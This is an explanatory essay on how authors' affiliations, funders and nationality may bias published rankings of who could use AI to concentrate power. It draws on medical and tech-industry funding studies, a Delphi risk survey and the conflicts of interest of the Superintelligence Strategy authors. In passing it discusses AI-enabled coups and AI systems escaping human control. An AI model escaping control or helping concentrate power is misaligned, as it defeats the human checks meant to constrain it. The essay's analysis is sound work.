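# How authors' affiliation, funding and nationality influence rankings of who might use AI to concentrate power

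## What rankings of AI power concentrators claim, and who writes them

A power concentrator is a person, firm or state that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to gain or entrench power beyond the reach of ordinary checks, such as courts, elections and rival firms. Executives, academics and policy analysts have published differing opinions about who is most likely to become one. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, puts the Chinese Communist Party first and AI companies fourth in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research institute Forethought, puts the leaders of frontier AI projects (the teams that build the most capable systems) among the people most likely to stage a coup.

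Forethought and Amodei describe the same mechanism but differ on who might use it to concentrate power. Rulers have always needed soldiers to obey them, officials to run the government, and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. If AI systems can do the same work for whoever controls them, a ruler needs less cooperation, and this check on power weakens.

Writers' jobs, funders and nationalities may explain how they rank those who might use AI to concentrate power. This is worth testing seriously, but testing it is harder than it looks because two rankings can seem opposed without contradicting each other.

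### The questions a ranking may answer

A ranking is any published ordering of actors who might use AI to concentrate power. It may be a numbered list or a single sentence naming the main threat, which puts one actor first and leaves the rest unordered. Governing Transformative AI's newsletter post *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* offers a serviceable definition of power, adapted from the sociologist Max Weber: an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even when others resist.

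With the terms fixed, an author still has to choose a question, and there are at least four to choose from.

One question is who is most likely to try to concentrate power. The evidence includes an actor's past conduct, declared aims and potential gains, so a government with a long record of repression will rank high. But an actor can also end up with power without trying to seize it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, the researcher Rose Hadshar said that she worries about military-style power grabs but also expects slower dynamics to matter a lot. AI may make some people extremely rich, perhaps a whole sector rather than one person or firm, and wealth buys other kinds of power. A ranking based only on who is likely to try would leave those people out.

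Who is most likely to succeed depends on means such as computing power and control of weapons or state offices, and on how many people would still have to go along. A company head with sole access to the best systems might rank high on this question without wanting to rule anyone.

Evidence alone does not settle whose success would be worst. That judgment depends on whether the winner would control one country or all of them, how long that control would last, and what would happen to the people under it. Two authors who agree on the facts may still disagree about whether a stronger autocracy abroad is worse than the loss of democracy at home.

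Finally, an author may ask who already holds most power, which is at least partly measurable because it concerns the present. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, works towards a compound measure of how much power different actors have to shape the AI ecosystem. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* starts from today's world, in which three men together own more than $1 trillion and nearly six billion people have no free and fair elections at home. Existing power makes further gains easier, but it does not by itself make an actor the most likely to escape the checks on it, since many powerful bodies face strong checks.

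A small example with invented figures shows how much the choice matters. Suppose two authors agree about everything. Both give a certain ruling party a 40 percent chance of trying to seize power with AI beyond its own borders, and a 5 percent chance of succeeding if it tries. Both give a certain company head only a 5 percent chance of trying, but a 60 percent chance of succeeding. Multiply the two figures for each actor:

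- ruling party: 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02, or 2 percent
- company head: 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, or 3 percent

An author who ranks by who is most likely to attempt to take power puts the party first, while one who ranks by who is most likely to succeed puts the company head first. If both also judge that the party's rule would be twice as bad, weighting for harm gives the party a score of 4 and the company head a 3, which puts the party first again. The published rankings therefore conflict even though no author lied and no employer pressured anyone.

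Amodei's and Forethought's rankings measure different things. Amodei orders his list by severity, and his criteria (access to AI, political power at the outset, a history of repression) combine several questions. Forethought ranks by likelihood and covers only coups. A party that already governs doesn't need a coup at home, so the Chinese Communist Party could be the gravest danger in a ranking by severity and have no entry of its own in a ranking of likely coups. The entries also differ in kind, since "head of state" is an office whose holder may be Chinese or American.

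Authors may still be biased, because an employer's interests can influence which question an author chooses to ask, before the author has weighed any evidence.

### Position and the four camps

An author's position is the author's employer, funders and nationality taken together. They can pull in different directions, which is one reason to keep all of them in view. A camp is a group of authors with similar positions. Four camps do most of the arguing over power concentrators:

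- **Defense-linked** authors work for, or take money from, a military, an intelligence body, or an arms or defense-technology contractor.
- **Company-linked** authors work for an AI company, or take money from one or from donors with a stake in one.
- **Academic critics** work mostly at universities and independent institutes and write against the power of large technology firms.
- **Non-US authors** are nationals of any country other than the United States, whoever employs them.

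The labels describe people's positions, not whether those positions are right. The camps still use them to judge who is right, and they accuse one another of overstating the threat from a foreign rival, being too lenient toward their own side, or forgetting what the Chinese state would do with AI.

Many authors belong to more than one camp. Amodei is clearly company-linked, but he also writes that Anthropic considers it important to provide AI to the intelligence and defense communities of the United States and its allies, which puts the company's staff at least close to the defense-linked camp. Kim and colleagues work at Carnegie Mellon University, the Australian National University and the institute Data & Society, so even a single academic paper can have authors in more than one country. A British researcher who criticizes the AI industry, works at an American university and has a grant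 from an AI company would fit three of the four descriptions.

Sorting authors is even harder, because a printed affiliation shows where somebody works but seldom who funds the work, and almost never the person's nationality. Readers have to piece together the rest from funding statements, biographies and disclosures, and some of it will stay unknown.

### The 2025 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a large survey on a closely related subject. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over repeated rounds, see how the others answered and why, and may then revise their answers. Its three rounds ran between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three. Experts needed two years in a relevant role or three substantive research contributions to qualify.

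The team listed 24 kinds of risk, from toxic content to cyberattacks. For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that organizations and governments add no new measures against AI risks ("business as usual"), and once assuming that organizations and governments make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts against them.

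Funding and affiliation matter for surveys as well as essays. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study by Saeri and colleagues, who state that the bank reviewed the design but had no say in how the team gathered, analyzed, interpreted or reported the data. Two co-authors list the bank as their affiliation. The core research team declares no competing interests, but acknowledges that some panelists who became co-authors may work for organizations with a commercial or policy interest in AI.

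The category closest to power concentrators was "power centralization". On average, the experts gave it an 18.0 percent probability of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 under business as usual (95 percent interval 12.1 to 24.8), and 11 percent with pragmatic efforts. When choosing the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5 percent of the experts included power centralization. Only weapons and cyberattacks were chosen more often, at 26.8 percent.

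These two headline figures come from different groups. All 272 experts were asked about their top concerns, but the 18.0 percent comes only from the 80 who claimed expertise in power centralization. They were specialists in AI risk with no particular record as forecasters, and Saeri and colleagues cite research in which domain experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters did. They add that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more worried than their colleagues.

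The 18.0 percent figure also covers more than the chance of an AI dictatorship. The experts were asked about any AI-driven concentration of power and resources that leads to an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality. "Catastrophic" could mean, among other things, more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". An expert who foresaw enormous financial losses and one who foresaw the end of free elections would both have put their points in the "catastrophic" category.

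The written comments suggest that the panelists had different things in mind. One expert pointed to the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of big American firms, which by that expert's figures were now mainly AI companies and made up 38 percent of the index. Another expected established firms to squeeze out new AI laboratories. A third imagined the largest AI companies selling data to a government that would use it for surveillance. The average combines all of these concerns, although they involve different culprits.

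The team asked the experts to rate risks, and then to rate how vulnerable seven types of actor were to each risk and how responsible they were for it. It never asked who would seize power. The seven types were developers of general-purpose AI, developers of specialized AI, deployers, infrastructure providers, governance actors, users, and people affected by AI. No state or company appears by name, and the Chinese government, the US government and a standards committee all fall under "governance actors".

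General-purpose AI developers and governance actors scored highest on responsibility for most risks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's summary for general readers, defines responsibility as a combination of an actor's obligation to address a risk, its capability to do so, and its causal influence on the harm. Of these, causal influence is closest to what a ranking of power concentrators needs. Experts gave a single score for all three, so a reader cannot tell whether a developer scored high because it was likely to cause the harm or because it was best placed to address it.

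Some panelists noticed the difficulty. Commenting on fraud, one rated governance actors "minimally responsible" and said that rating them higher would be like holding judges responsible for crimes. Others gave the same actors the highest ratings because governments have a duty to protect the public. The panelists disagreed mostly about what "responsible" means, rather than about governments.

Could the study show whether employer or country changes the answers? It records who was on the panel. The supplement gives the following numbers, in which 227 experts reported a type of employer and 211 a region:

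| Employer type | Experts | Region | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 102 | North America | 91 |
| Other research organization | 54 | Europe | 76 |
| Other company | 30 | Asia | 17 |
| Other organization | 20 | Oceania | 15 |
| Government | 12 | Middle East | 6 |
| Frontier AI company | 9 | All other regions | 6 |

Saeri and colleagues do not break down the answers by employer or region. They also omit employers from the comments they print, to protect the experts' anonymity. They say all their data are public, so someone could make the comparison if the files list employer and region with each answer.

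The result would be weak in any case, because the groups are too small to compare. Only two or three staff of frontier AI companies and about five experts from Asia estimated the severity of power centralization, if both groups claimed expertise in it at the panel's average rate. Affiliations on the author list would not help much, since more than thirty of the 188 co-authors give theirs as "Independent".

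Saeri and colleagues argue that anonymous, aggregated answers limit how far individual interests can sway the results. That is surely right for one interested expert among dozens, but it is less reassuring about an outlook that much of the panel shares, and more than two-thirds of those who reported a type of employer worked at universities or other research organizations. Anonymity also prevents panelists from discounting a comment according to who wrote it, even as it stops a famous name from swaying them.

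No published study appears to measure how authors' employers, funders and nationalities affect their rankings of who might use AI to concentrate power. A survey could measure this by asking every respondent to rank the same named actors on the same question, then reporting the answers by employer, funder and nationality. It would need enough respondents from AI companies, defense bodies and China to compare those groups with others.

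## How funding and employment change what researchers conclude

Researchers have measured the effect of funding most thoroughly in medicine, where companies pay for many trials of their own products. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies with studies funded by other sources. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95 percent interval 1.17 to 1.37), so if 60 of every 100 other studies found that a drug worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

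The flaws covered by standard checklists for trial quality did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies were, if anything, better at keeping people from knowing who got which treatment (blinding). But their conclusions agreed less often with their results (risk ratio 0.83), though only six papers looked at this. Some of the favorable slant seems to enter when authors describe their results in words.

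Employment shows a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena et al., 2023) covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favored the sponsor in 91.5 percent of those with an industry employee among the authors and 78.8 percent of those without one.

Gaps like these could arise without any bias, because companies may test better drugs. To address this, Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials of the same psychiatric drugs against the same rivals under different sponsors. For example, the drug maker Wyeth was the sole funder of fourteen trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Prozac. Effexor did better in twelve of those trials, but in only one of the three that others funded. Across the whole sample, a drug looked 49 percent more effective when its own maker sponsored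 the trial. Oostrom also found that companies do test better drugs and compare them with weaker ones, so a simple comparison of sponsored and independent trials mixes the effect of funding with differences in the drugs being compared.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes the main ways funding changes what researchers conclude, with examples from tobacco, soft drinks and social media. Many of these involve no fraud, and some do not require anyone to change their mind.

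### Industrial selection

Industrial selection means that companies fund researchers who already hold convenient views, which shifts the field without changing anyone's mind. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, take their main example from heart medicine. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard gave the drugs only to high-risk patients and judged them by whether patients died, which took years to find out. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks.

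Drug companies funded researchers who used the quick method. These researchers published many papers, wrote textbooks and sat on advisory panels of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. Eventually researchers without company funding adopted the method too. Then a large randomized trial found that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate, the drugs had already caused tens of thousands of deaths, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

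Morganroth held the same views before and after he began working with the companies. Winkle's views changed. He found signs of deadly side effects and began to test the drugs more strictly, and the companies cancelled his contracts. Holman and Bruner conclude that the companies did not need to corrupt anybody. Many of the researchers the companies funded took leading roles in the trial that exposed the drugs' dangers.

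Suppose 100 researchers write about AI and power, and each publishes one paper a year. Fifty name a foreign state as the main threat, and fifty name AI companies. An AI company then gives a grant to each researcher who names the state, which pays for two extra papers a year. Some years later, ten researchers on each side retire. Twenty students replace them and take their views from what they have read, so fifteen name the state and five name the companies. The newcomers who name the state get grants too.

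| | Name the foreign state | Name AI companies | Share naming the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers a year before the grants | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Papers a year after the grants | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| Researchers after the retirements | 55 | 45 | 55% |
| Papers a year after the retirements | 165 | 45 | 79% |

The published balance moves from even to three to one without any of the 100 researchers changing their mind. After the retirements, opinion in the field has shifted too, still without any individual changing their mind. A critic who checked each grant holder's earlier papers would find nothing wrong with any of them. The effect is visible only in the totals of who received money and how much they published.

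Holman and Bruner built a computer model in which the researchers also learn from evidence. Twenty simulated researchers choose between two treatments, one that works 50 percent of the time and another that works 45 percent of the time. They test whichever looks better to them and share the results. Their methods differ, and some make the worse treatment look better than it is. Industry pays for extra tests by researchers whose methods favor that treatment enough, and newcomers are more likely to copy the methods of productive researchers.

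Even modest industry funding made the group less likely to settle on the better treatment, and larger grants reduced the likelihood further. Funding had no such effect when everyone used the same method, because industry then had no reason to favor one researcher over another. Public funding improved the outcome only when the funder ignored industry-paid work in judging who was productive. A public funder that counted this work and rewarded the most productive researchers made the outcome even worse, because industry had already made the researchers it favored productive.

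### Choosing the question, or pointing to another cause

A funder can also pay for work on a topic without caring much what the researchers think. The papers may be sound, and the funder's influence shows up as a disproportionate number of papers on that topic. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of imbalance in 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They grouped the papers into five topics and checked which papers had an author with recent funding, collaboration or employment ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft.

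Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and scarce in research on how the platforms behave. This fits the worry that companies prefer research about users to research about products. But papers with ties were neither unusually common nor scarce in research on mental health, where the platforms also have a great deal at stake, so the companies are apparently not steering researchers away from every topic that could hurt them.

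Researchers may also neglect a topic for innocent reasons. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found 10 on harms to users' thinking and mental health, such as losing skills or becoming addicted to chatbots. They attribute this partly to industry's influence on academic research, but also to such harms being harder to detect than, say, violent content, and to companies prioritizing risks that the law already covers. They say this list of causes is based heavily on their own perception.

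Bak-Coleman and O'Connor's group use the term "industrial distraction" for research that draws attention to a different cause of the same harm. Coca-Cola has funded extensive research on the link between inactivity and obesity. Tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer. Facebook argued in its own study that users were more responsible for polarization than its algorithm was.

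This kind of research is hard to object to because it can be true and even important. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, for example, but research on it can leave a misleading impression about tobacco. A reader can correct that impression only by asking how much of the harm each cause accounts for. Funding records can show who paid for the research, if anyone can find them. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, press reports in 2015 revealed that Coca-Cola had funded a nonprofit that played down the role of diet in obesity. The nonprofit then shut down.

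### Publication and design

Companies often learn about a harm before anyone else does, and they can keep quiet about it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite asbestos makers, who saw their own employees fall ill, and Exxon, whose research in the late 1970s predicted global warming very accurately. A company can also publish only favorable findings. Meta has published studies which found that Facebook helps people to grieve, live longer and vote. Each finding may well be correct, but outsiders cannot know which other findings Meta did not publish.

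Detecting selective publication requires a record of the research from before publication, and such records exist in medicine. The James Lind Library, which documents the history of treatment testing, describes how Chan and colleagues compared 274 trial plans that a Danish ethics committee had received in the 1990s with the later reports. Whether the trial researchers reported an outcome depended systematically on whether the result was statistically significant, though they denied suppressing anything.

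Selective publication also accounts for most of the effect Oostrom measured. The advantage of sponsored drugs shrank when she added unpublished trials to her data, and it was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance.

Design choices affect conclusions earlier, when researchers decide what to measure and what will count as a finding. In one study, Meta's researchers looked for benefits to users' well-being and accepted results with a p-value below 0.1. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. A later collaboration with academics looked for harm around the 2020 US election and used a stricter standard. Leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6 percent reduction in votes for Donald Trump. The p-value was 0.015 but rose to 0.076 after the researchers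 corrected for the number of tests, so they treated the result as not significant, although it would have met the earlier study's threshold.

Correcting for many tests is good practice, so the complaint is that the two studies applied different standards. That difference doesn't prove that anyone chose the standards to suit Meta. Readers can at least find design choices in the methods section and question them. In the drug trials Oostrom studied, design choices seem to have mattered less than which trials were published. She found no sign that sponsors favored their own drugs through dosage, trial length or choice of patients, though she could test only the features that trial reports record.

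### Access and self-censorship

People who study a platform usually need its owner's data, whereas drug researchers can recruit their own patients. Platform companies can therefore influence research by deciding who gets the data and on what terms. Researchers who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing program with Meta, waited almost two years for the data. After they had written several papers, it emerged that the data left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. X told some researchers to delete the data they held or pay $42,000 a month.

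Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not claim that Meta deliberately caused the faults in the Social Science One data. Carelessness would have had much the same result, because outsiders had no second source to check the data against. Restricted access leaves little evidence except missing studies and any data agreements that are eventually published. In the election collaboration, every experimental design needed Meta's approval, and the independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission".

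Self-censorship leaves the least evidence, because an author who expects trouble can drop a sentence or a whole project without telling anyone. Researchers who depend on a company for data may avoid publishing work that could lead the company to cut off their access. Some also have reason to fear being sued, since X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate after the group reported a rise in hate speech on the platform.

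Employees have more to lose. Meta staff have told the US Congress that company lawyers advised researchers not to gather certain sensitive data, including data about children who used its virtual reality products. They also accused the company of deleting evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. None of this shows how common self-censorship is, but confidential interviews might, or comparing what people write before and after they leave a job.

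### How much of the funding readers can see

Most of these traces are useful only if readers know who paid, and in social media research they usually don't. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues found that 49 percent of the 295 papers they studied had a tie to industry that the journals' rules would have required authors to disclose. A reader could find a tie in the paper in only 20 percent of cases. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had such a tie.

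The true share is probably higher. The team checked the CVs of academics who had edited the papers and found that public records captured only 14 percent of the years in which companies funded those editors. The authors also disclose their own ties to technology companies. Google and Meta each paid for accommodation at a conference that some of them attended, and two belong to a university center that has taken money from Microsoft.

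Company support was also concentrated. Only 21 percent of the 1,210 authors had any company tie, and the top tenth accounted for 79 percent of the support, measured in years of funding or collaboration. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but so would companies simply wanting to work with well-known scientists.

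The best-known count of industry ties in AI research comes from *The Grey Hoodie Project*, a 2021 paper in which Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology firms with the tobacco industry. They found that 59 percent of papers on the ethics and social effects of AI in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology firm. The figure is now dated, because it was published before ChatGPT was released and before many of today's AI companies became major funders.

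In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined the funding acknowledged in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. They found that 12 percent of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with public or nonprofit funding and 2 percent of papers with no acknowledged funding.

| Funding | Papers | Median citations | h-index | h-index as share of papers |
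|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 570 | 12% |
| Public or nonprofit | 25,190 | 44 | 893 | 4% |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 380 | 2% |

The percentages of highly cited papers aren't directly comparable, because each group's h-index set its own threshold. An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each, so a paper needed 570 citations to count as highly cited in the industry group, 893 in the public and nonprofit group, and 380 in the unfunded group. The median is a fairer measure, and industry is still well ahead by that measure.

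Gnewuch and Ruas also report a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations, and say that funding accounts for 13.3 percent of the variation. The usual method is to square the correlation, which gives less than 2 percent. They emphasize industry's "insularity" too, but industry-funded papers showed only a 2 percent bias toward citing other industry-funded papers, a smaller bias than the other two groups showed toward their own.

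Citations measure attention, so this evidence doesn't show that company money changed anyone's conclusions. It does suggest that the gap in the invented example could be wider in practice, if readers see more funded papers and also pay more attention to each one.

### Bought opinions and selected ones

In the example of the 100 researchers, the opinions came first and attracted the grants, which is a case of reverse causation. So even if a reader finds that every author with a grant from an AI company names a foreign state as the main threat, the grants may not have produced the opinions.

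In a second hypothetical field, funding does change what researchers conclude. This field also starts with 50 researchers on each side, but the company pays 25 of its critics to change sides. Everyone continues to publish one paper a year, so 75% of papers now name the foreign state, and every funded author names it. Both were also true of the first field after the grants, so counting papers and funders would not distinguish the two fields. The funded authors' earlier work would, because those in the first field had always named the state, while those in the second used to name the companies.

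It is also hard to separate the effect of a researcher's job from the views they already held. Someone who already fears China has more reason to work for a defense body, and someone who trusts an AI company is more likely to join it.

Comparing funders with opposite interests does little to show whether funding changes researchers' minds. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2016) examined reviews of whether artificial sweeteners affect weight. Three of the four reviews that the sweetener industry paid for had favorable results, compared with 1 of the 23 without industry sponsorship. All four that competing industries paid for reached unfavorable conclusions. The numbers are tiny, but the conclusions clearly follow the funder's interest, as they would whether funders had changed the reviewers' minds or had picked reviewers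 who already agreed with them.

A better test is to follow the same authors through a change of employer or funder. A researcher would compare what each author wrote on one question before and after the move with what similar authors who did not move wrote over the same years. The comparison group matters because events such as a new weapon or a scandal can change many authors' minds at once. If authors change their rankings only after they move, the new position probably influenced them, but if the rankings changed earlier, the change of opinion may have led to the move.

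Even this test has limits, because people learn things in a new job, and somebody who joins an AI company may trust it more, or less, for good reasons. People also tend to leave when they already disagree with their employer. Changes that authors did not choose, such as a funder closing a program for reasons unrelated to their work, would be more convincing evidence. Another option is to compare applicants who barely won a grant with those who barely missed it.

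Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2018), in *Hall of Mirrors*, come closest to such a test for written opinions. They used tax records to trace grants from the charitable arms of large US corporations to nonprofits, then compared the comments that the corporations and nonprofits sent to federal agencies about proposed rules. Shortly after a grant, a nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as its donor, and its comments resembled the donor's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. Bertrand and colleagues conclude that corporations use grants to induce favorable comments.

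The timing makes that conclusion more plausible, since a nonprofit's long-standing sympathies cannot explain why it speaks up just after the money arrives. But a corporation might also give to groups it expects to speak up soon, and a grant may pay for the staff time to write down an opinion the nonprofit already held.

### Which channels apply to rankings of power concentrators

Rankings of who might use AI to concentrate power contain no trial results, so figures from medicine such as 1.27 or 49 percent do not apply to them. There is also no agreed outcome for classifying a ranking as favorable or unfavorable. A ranking is almost entirely conclusion, so if any finding from medicine applies, it is that conclusions match results less closely in sponsored studies.

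Selective publication partly applies to these rankings. A think tank or company can shelve a report that names the wrong actor, but there is no register or similar record of planned rankings to compare with the published ones. Design choices such as dosage and statistical thresholds are mostly irrelevant, but the choice of panel and the wording still matter in a survey. In the 2025 Delphi study, for example, participants gave a single score to cover both blame for a risk and the ability to fix it. In an essay, design is hard to separate from the choice of question.

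AI companies know more than outsiders do about what their systems can do and who controls them, and governments keep much of their evidence about foreign rivals secret. Outsiders therefore have to rank actors partly on public information, which can make a secretive actor look either harmless or sinister. An insider who uses private knowledge may be better informed, but readers can't check claims based on it.

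Industrial selection applies most directly, because authors disagree widely about who is the main threat and funders can choose among them. Defense companies' donations to think tanks and philanthropists' grants to AI safety groups could both shift the balance of published views without changing any author's mind. A decisive trial eventually settled the question about the heart drugs, but nothing comparable is likely to settle who would seize power with AI, at least not in time to be useful.

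Authors also censor themselves, most obviously when they would have to name their own employer. The only sign of this is a missing name, but an author may also leave a name out because the evidence against that actor is weak.

Funders can influence a ranking by choosing which questions researchers study, even when nobody hides anything. A company that doesn't want to be ranked first can fund research on which governments have the worst records of repression, and a government can fund research on which companies have the most computing power. Both sets of findings may be accurate. But only one actor can be ranked first, so sound evidence about one danger pushes the others down the list, just as accurate research on asbestos drew attention away from tobacco.

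## Defense-linked analysts and the focus on China

Defense-linked authors often name China as the main danger from advanced AI. Critics call them hawkish, meaning that they exaggerate the threat from a foreign rival and so feed an arms race. Much of the critics' evidence concerns money. Arms contractors fund many of the think tanks that write about China, and some authors run or own companies that sell to the US defense department. But the camp's most prominent text on advanced AI is less clearly hawkish than its authors' business interests would suggest.

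### *Superintelligence Strategy*

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI to nuclear weapons and name three threats to national security: rival states, "rogue actors" such as terrorists, and AI systems that escape human control. China is the rival state they name most often. They warn that it might invade Taiwan, which the West depends on for its most advanced AI chips, and that an invasion could make China the world's only dominant power.

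Their central argument, however, counts against an American bid for dominance as much as a Chinese one. A commission that advises the US Congress had proposed a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the idea, arguing that if one state came close to a monopoly on such a system, its rivals would expect either domination or a catastrophic accident, so they would sabotage the project first. The rivals could start with spying and covert tampering, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

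The authors also don't treat China as the main concern on every issue. They worry less about a rival superpower stealing an AI model than about someone publishing one that could help make weapons of mass destruction, because terrorists would be more likely to use it. They want China to cooperate in tracking AI chips, and they oppose driving Chinese researchers out of American AI companies.

They leave out the possibility that a US president or the head of an AI company could use AI to escape the checks on power at home. They warn that AI surveillance might sustain an "unshakable totalitarian regime" but do not say whose. They come closest to the domestic danger in a passage on automation, where they suggest that the owners of data centers could capture most of the economic gains. A government could redistribute those gains but later stop. They therefore propose giving each citizen a key to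 a portion of computing power that only that person could use or lease, which would preserve some of workers' current leverage.

The omission weakens the strategy, because MAIM depends on foreign rivals to enforce it. Beijing has a strong reason to sabotage an American project that threatens China, but much less reason to stop an American leader who uses AI only to rule Americans. Some of the paper's other proposals would also give such a leader more tools, including AI in military command, chips that need regular authorization to keep running, and fewer limits on vetting AI companies' staff. The authors intend these measures to be used against smugglers, spies and foreign armies, and they want humans to approve serious attacks.

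### The authors' contracts and investments

Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which labels data for training AI systems and sells to the military. In the month the paper appeared, Scale AI announced a Pentagon contract for AI in military planning and operations (*Introducing Thunderforge*, 2025). NBC San Diego reported that the contract was worth millions of dollars (*Scale AI announces multimillion-dollar defense deal*). The paper urges states to build AI into command and control, which is close to what Scale AI had just agreed to supply. The company won a further $100 million contract in September 2025 and a $500 million one in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government (*Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal*, 2026). There is no sign that the paper helped the company win them, but Wang was recommending a policy that his company stood to gain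 from.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had an interest in another recommendation, to expand drone manufacturing. He was building a company to mass-produce drones that find their targets with AI, according to Forbes reporting reprinted in UAS Vision's *Eric Schmidt’s Secret ‘White Stork’ Project Aims to Build AI Combat Drones*. He had also promoted drones in newspaper articles about the war in Ukraine, according to another Forbes piece reprinted there, *Eric Schmidt is Secretly Testing AI Military Drones*.

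Only part of Schmidt's business interests is public. In *Witness Disclosure Requirement*, a form he filed before testifying to a House committee, Schmidt (2023) reported "numerous investments" without listing them, but named some of the companies he served as a director, officer or adviser, including Rebellion Defense. When he earlier joined the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary federal body, he filed a 38-page financial disclosure. The privacy group EPIC reports that the government withheld all 38 pages in response to a freedom-of-information request.

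Money explains much less about the lead author, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS). He told Fortune (2024) that Scale AI paid him $12 a year as an adviser, with no equity. He also advised Elon Musk's company xAI for $1 a year, again without equity, according to a conference biography, SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025). When he took the xAI post in 2023, VentureBeat reported that CAIS got more than 90 percent of its funding through Open Philanthropy, a funder with no arms business. The Scale AI payment technically makes Hendrycks defense-linked, but such a small sum can hardly have influenced his opinion. He may have valued the connection for other reasons, since he had been working with Scale AI on research. He was also already arguing that AI is a security matter before CAIS moved closer to the national security establishment by setting up a Frontier Security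 Institute to work with it.

Because the three authors are in such different positions, outsiders can't tell who wanted which recommendation. Some of the recommendations would also cost the AI industry money. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to test AI safeguards and developers to be partly liable when someone uses their systems to cause great harm. They also suggest a tax on AI services. A paper written only to increase the authors' profits would probably not include these proposals.

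### Schmidt's earlier warnings

Schmidt had named China more bluntly before. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* (2024) quotes what he and Robert Work wrote in the reports of the National Security Commission, which Schmidt chaired with Work as vice chairman. In 2019 they feared that "strategic competitors" would use AI to threaten Americans and their allies. In the final report of 2021 they wrote that China's "plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans". Schmidt told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in May 2023 that the contest with China would affect the future of free societies and democratic governments.

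Schmidt wrote or co-wrote the commission's reports, the testimony and *Superintelligence Strategy*, so their agreement about China is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected authors would be. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog that investigates technology companies, also chose these passages for an article about Schmidt and China, so they are a poor guide to the commission's other concerns.

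The same article reports facts that make it less clear that Schmidt talked up the Chinese threat for profit. In 2019, while he chaired the commission, his family foundation put nearly $17 million into a fund that feeds Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese investment firm with large holdings in Chinese AI. Two years later, the commission's final report described Hillhouse as a "$60 billion behemoth" to illustrate the competition the West faced. According to a Tsinghua University summary, Schmidt told a former deputy foreign minister in Beijing in November 2019 that the United States should treat China as a competitor, not an enemy, and let it develop AI.

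So Schmidt stood to gain if the Pentagon bought more drones, and his foundation stood to gain if Chinese AI companies did well. This may be hypocrisy, as the article implies, or a billionaire's ordinary diversification. Either way, a reader could have predicted either hawkish or dovish views on China from his investments. Wang's record is mixed too. Jeans and Cai report in *Defense Contractor Scale AI Quietly Scrapped Deal With Chinese-Owned TikTok* that he pursued business with TikTok in 2022, even as he was becoming known for warning about China. Scale AI later dropped the deal over security concerns.

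### Contractors' gifts to think tanks

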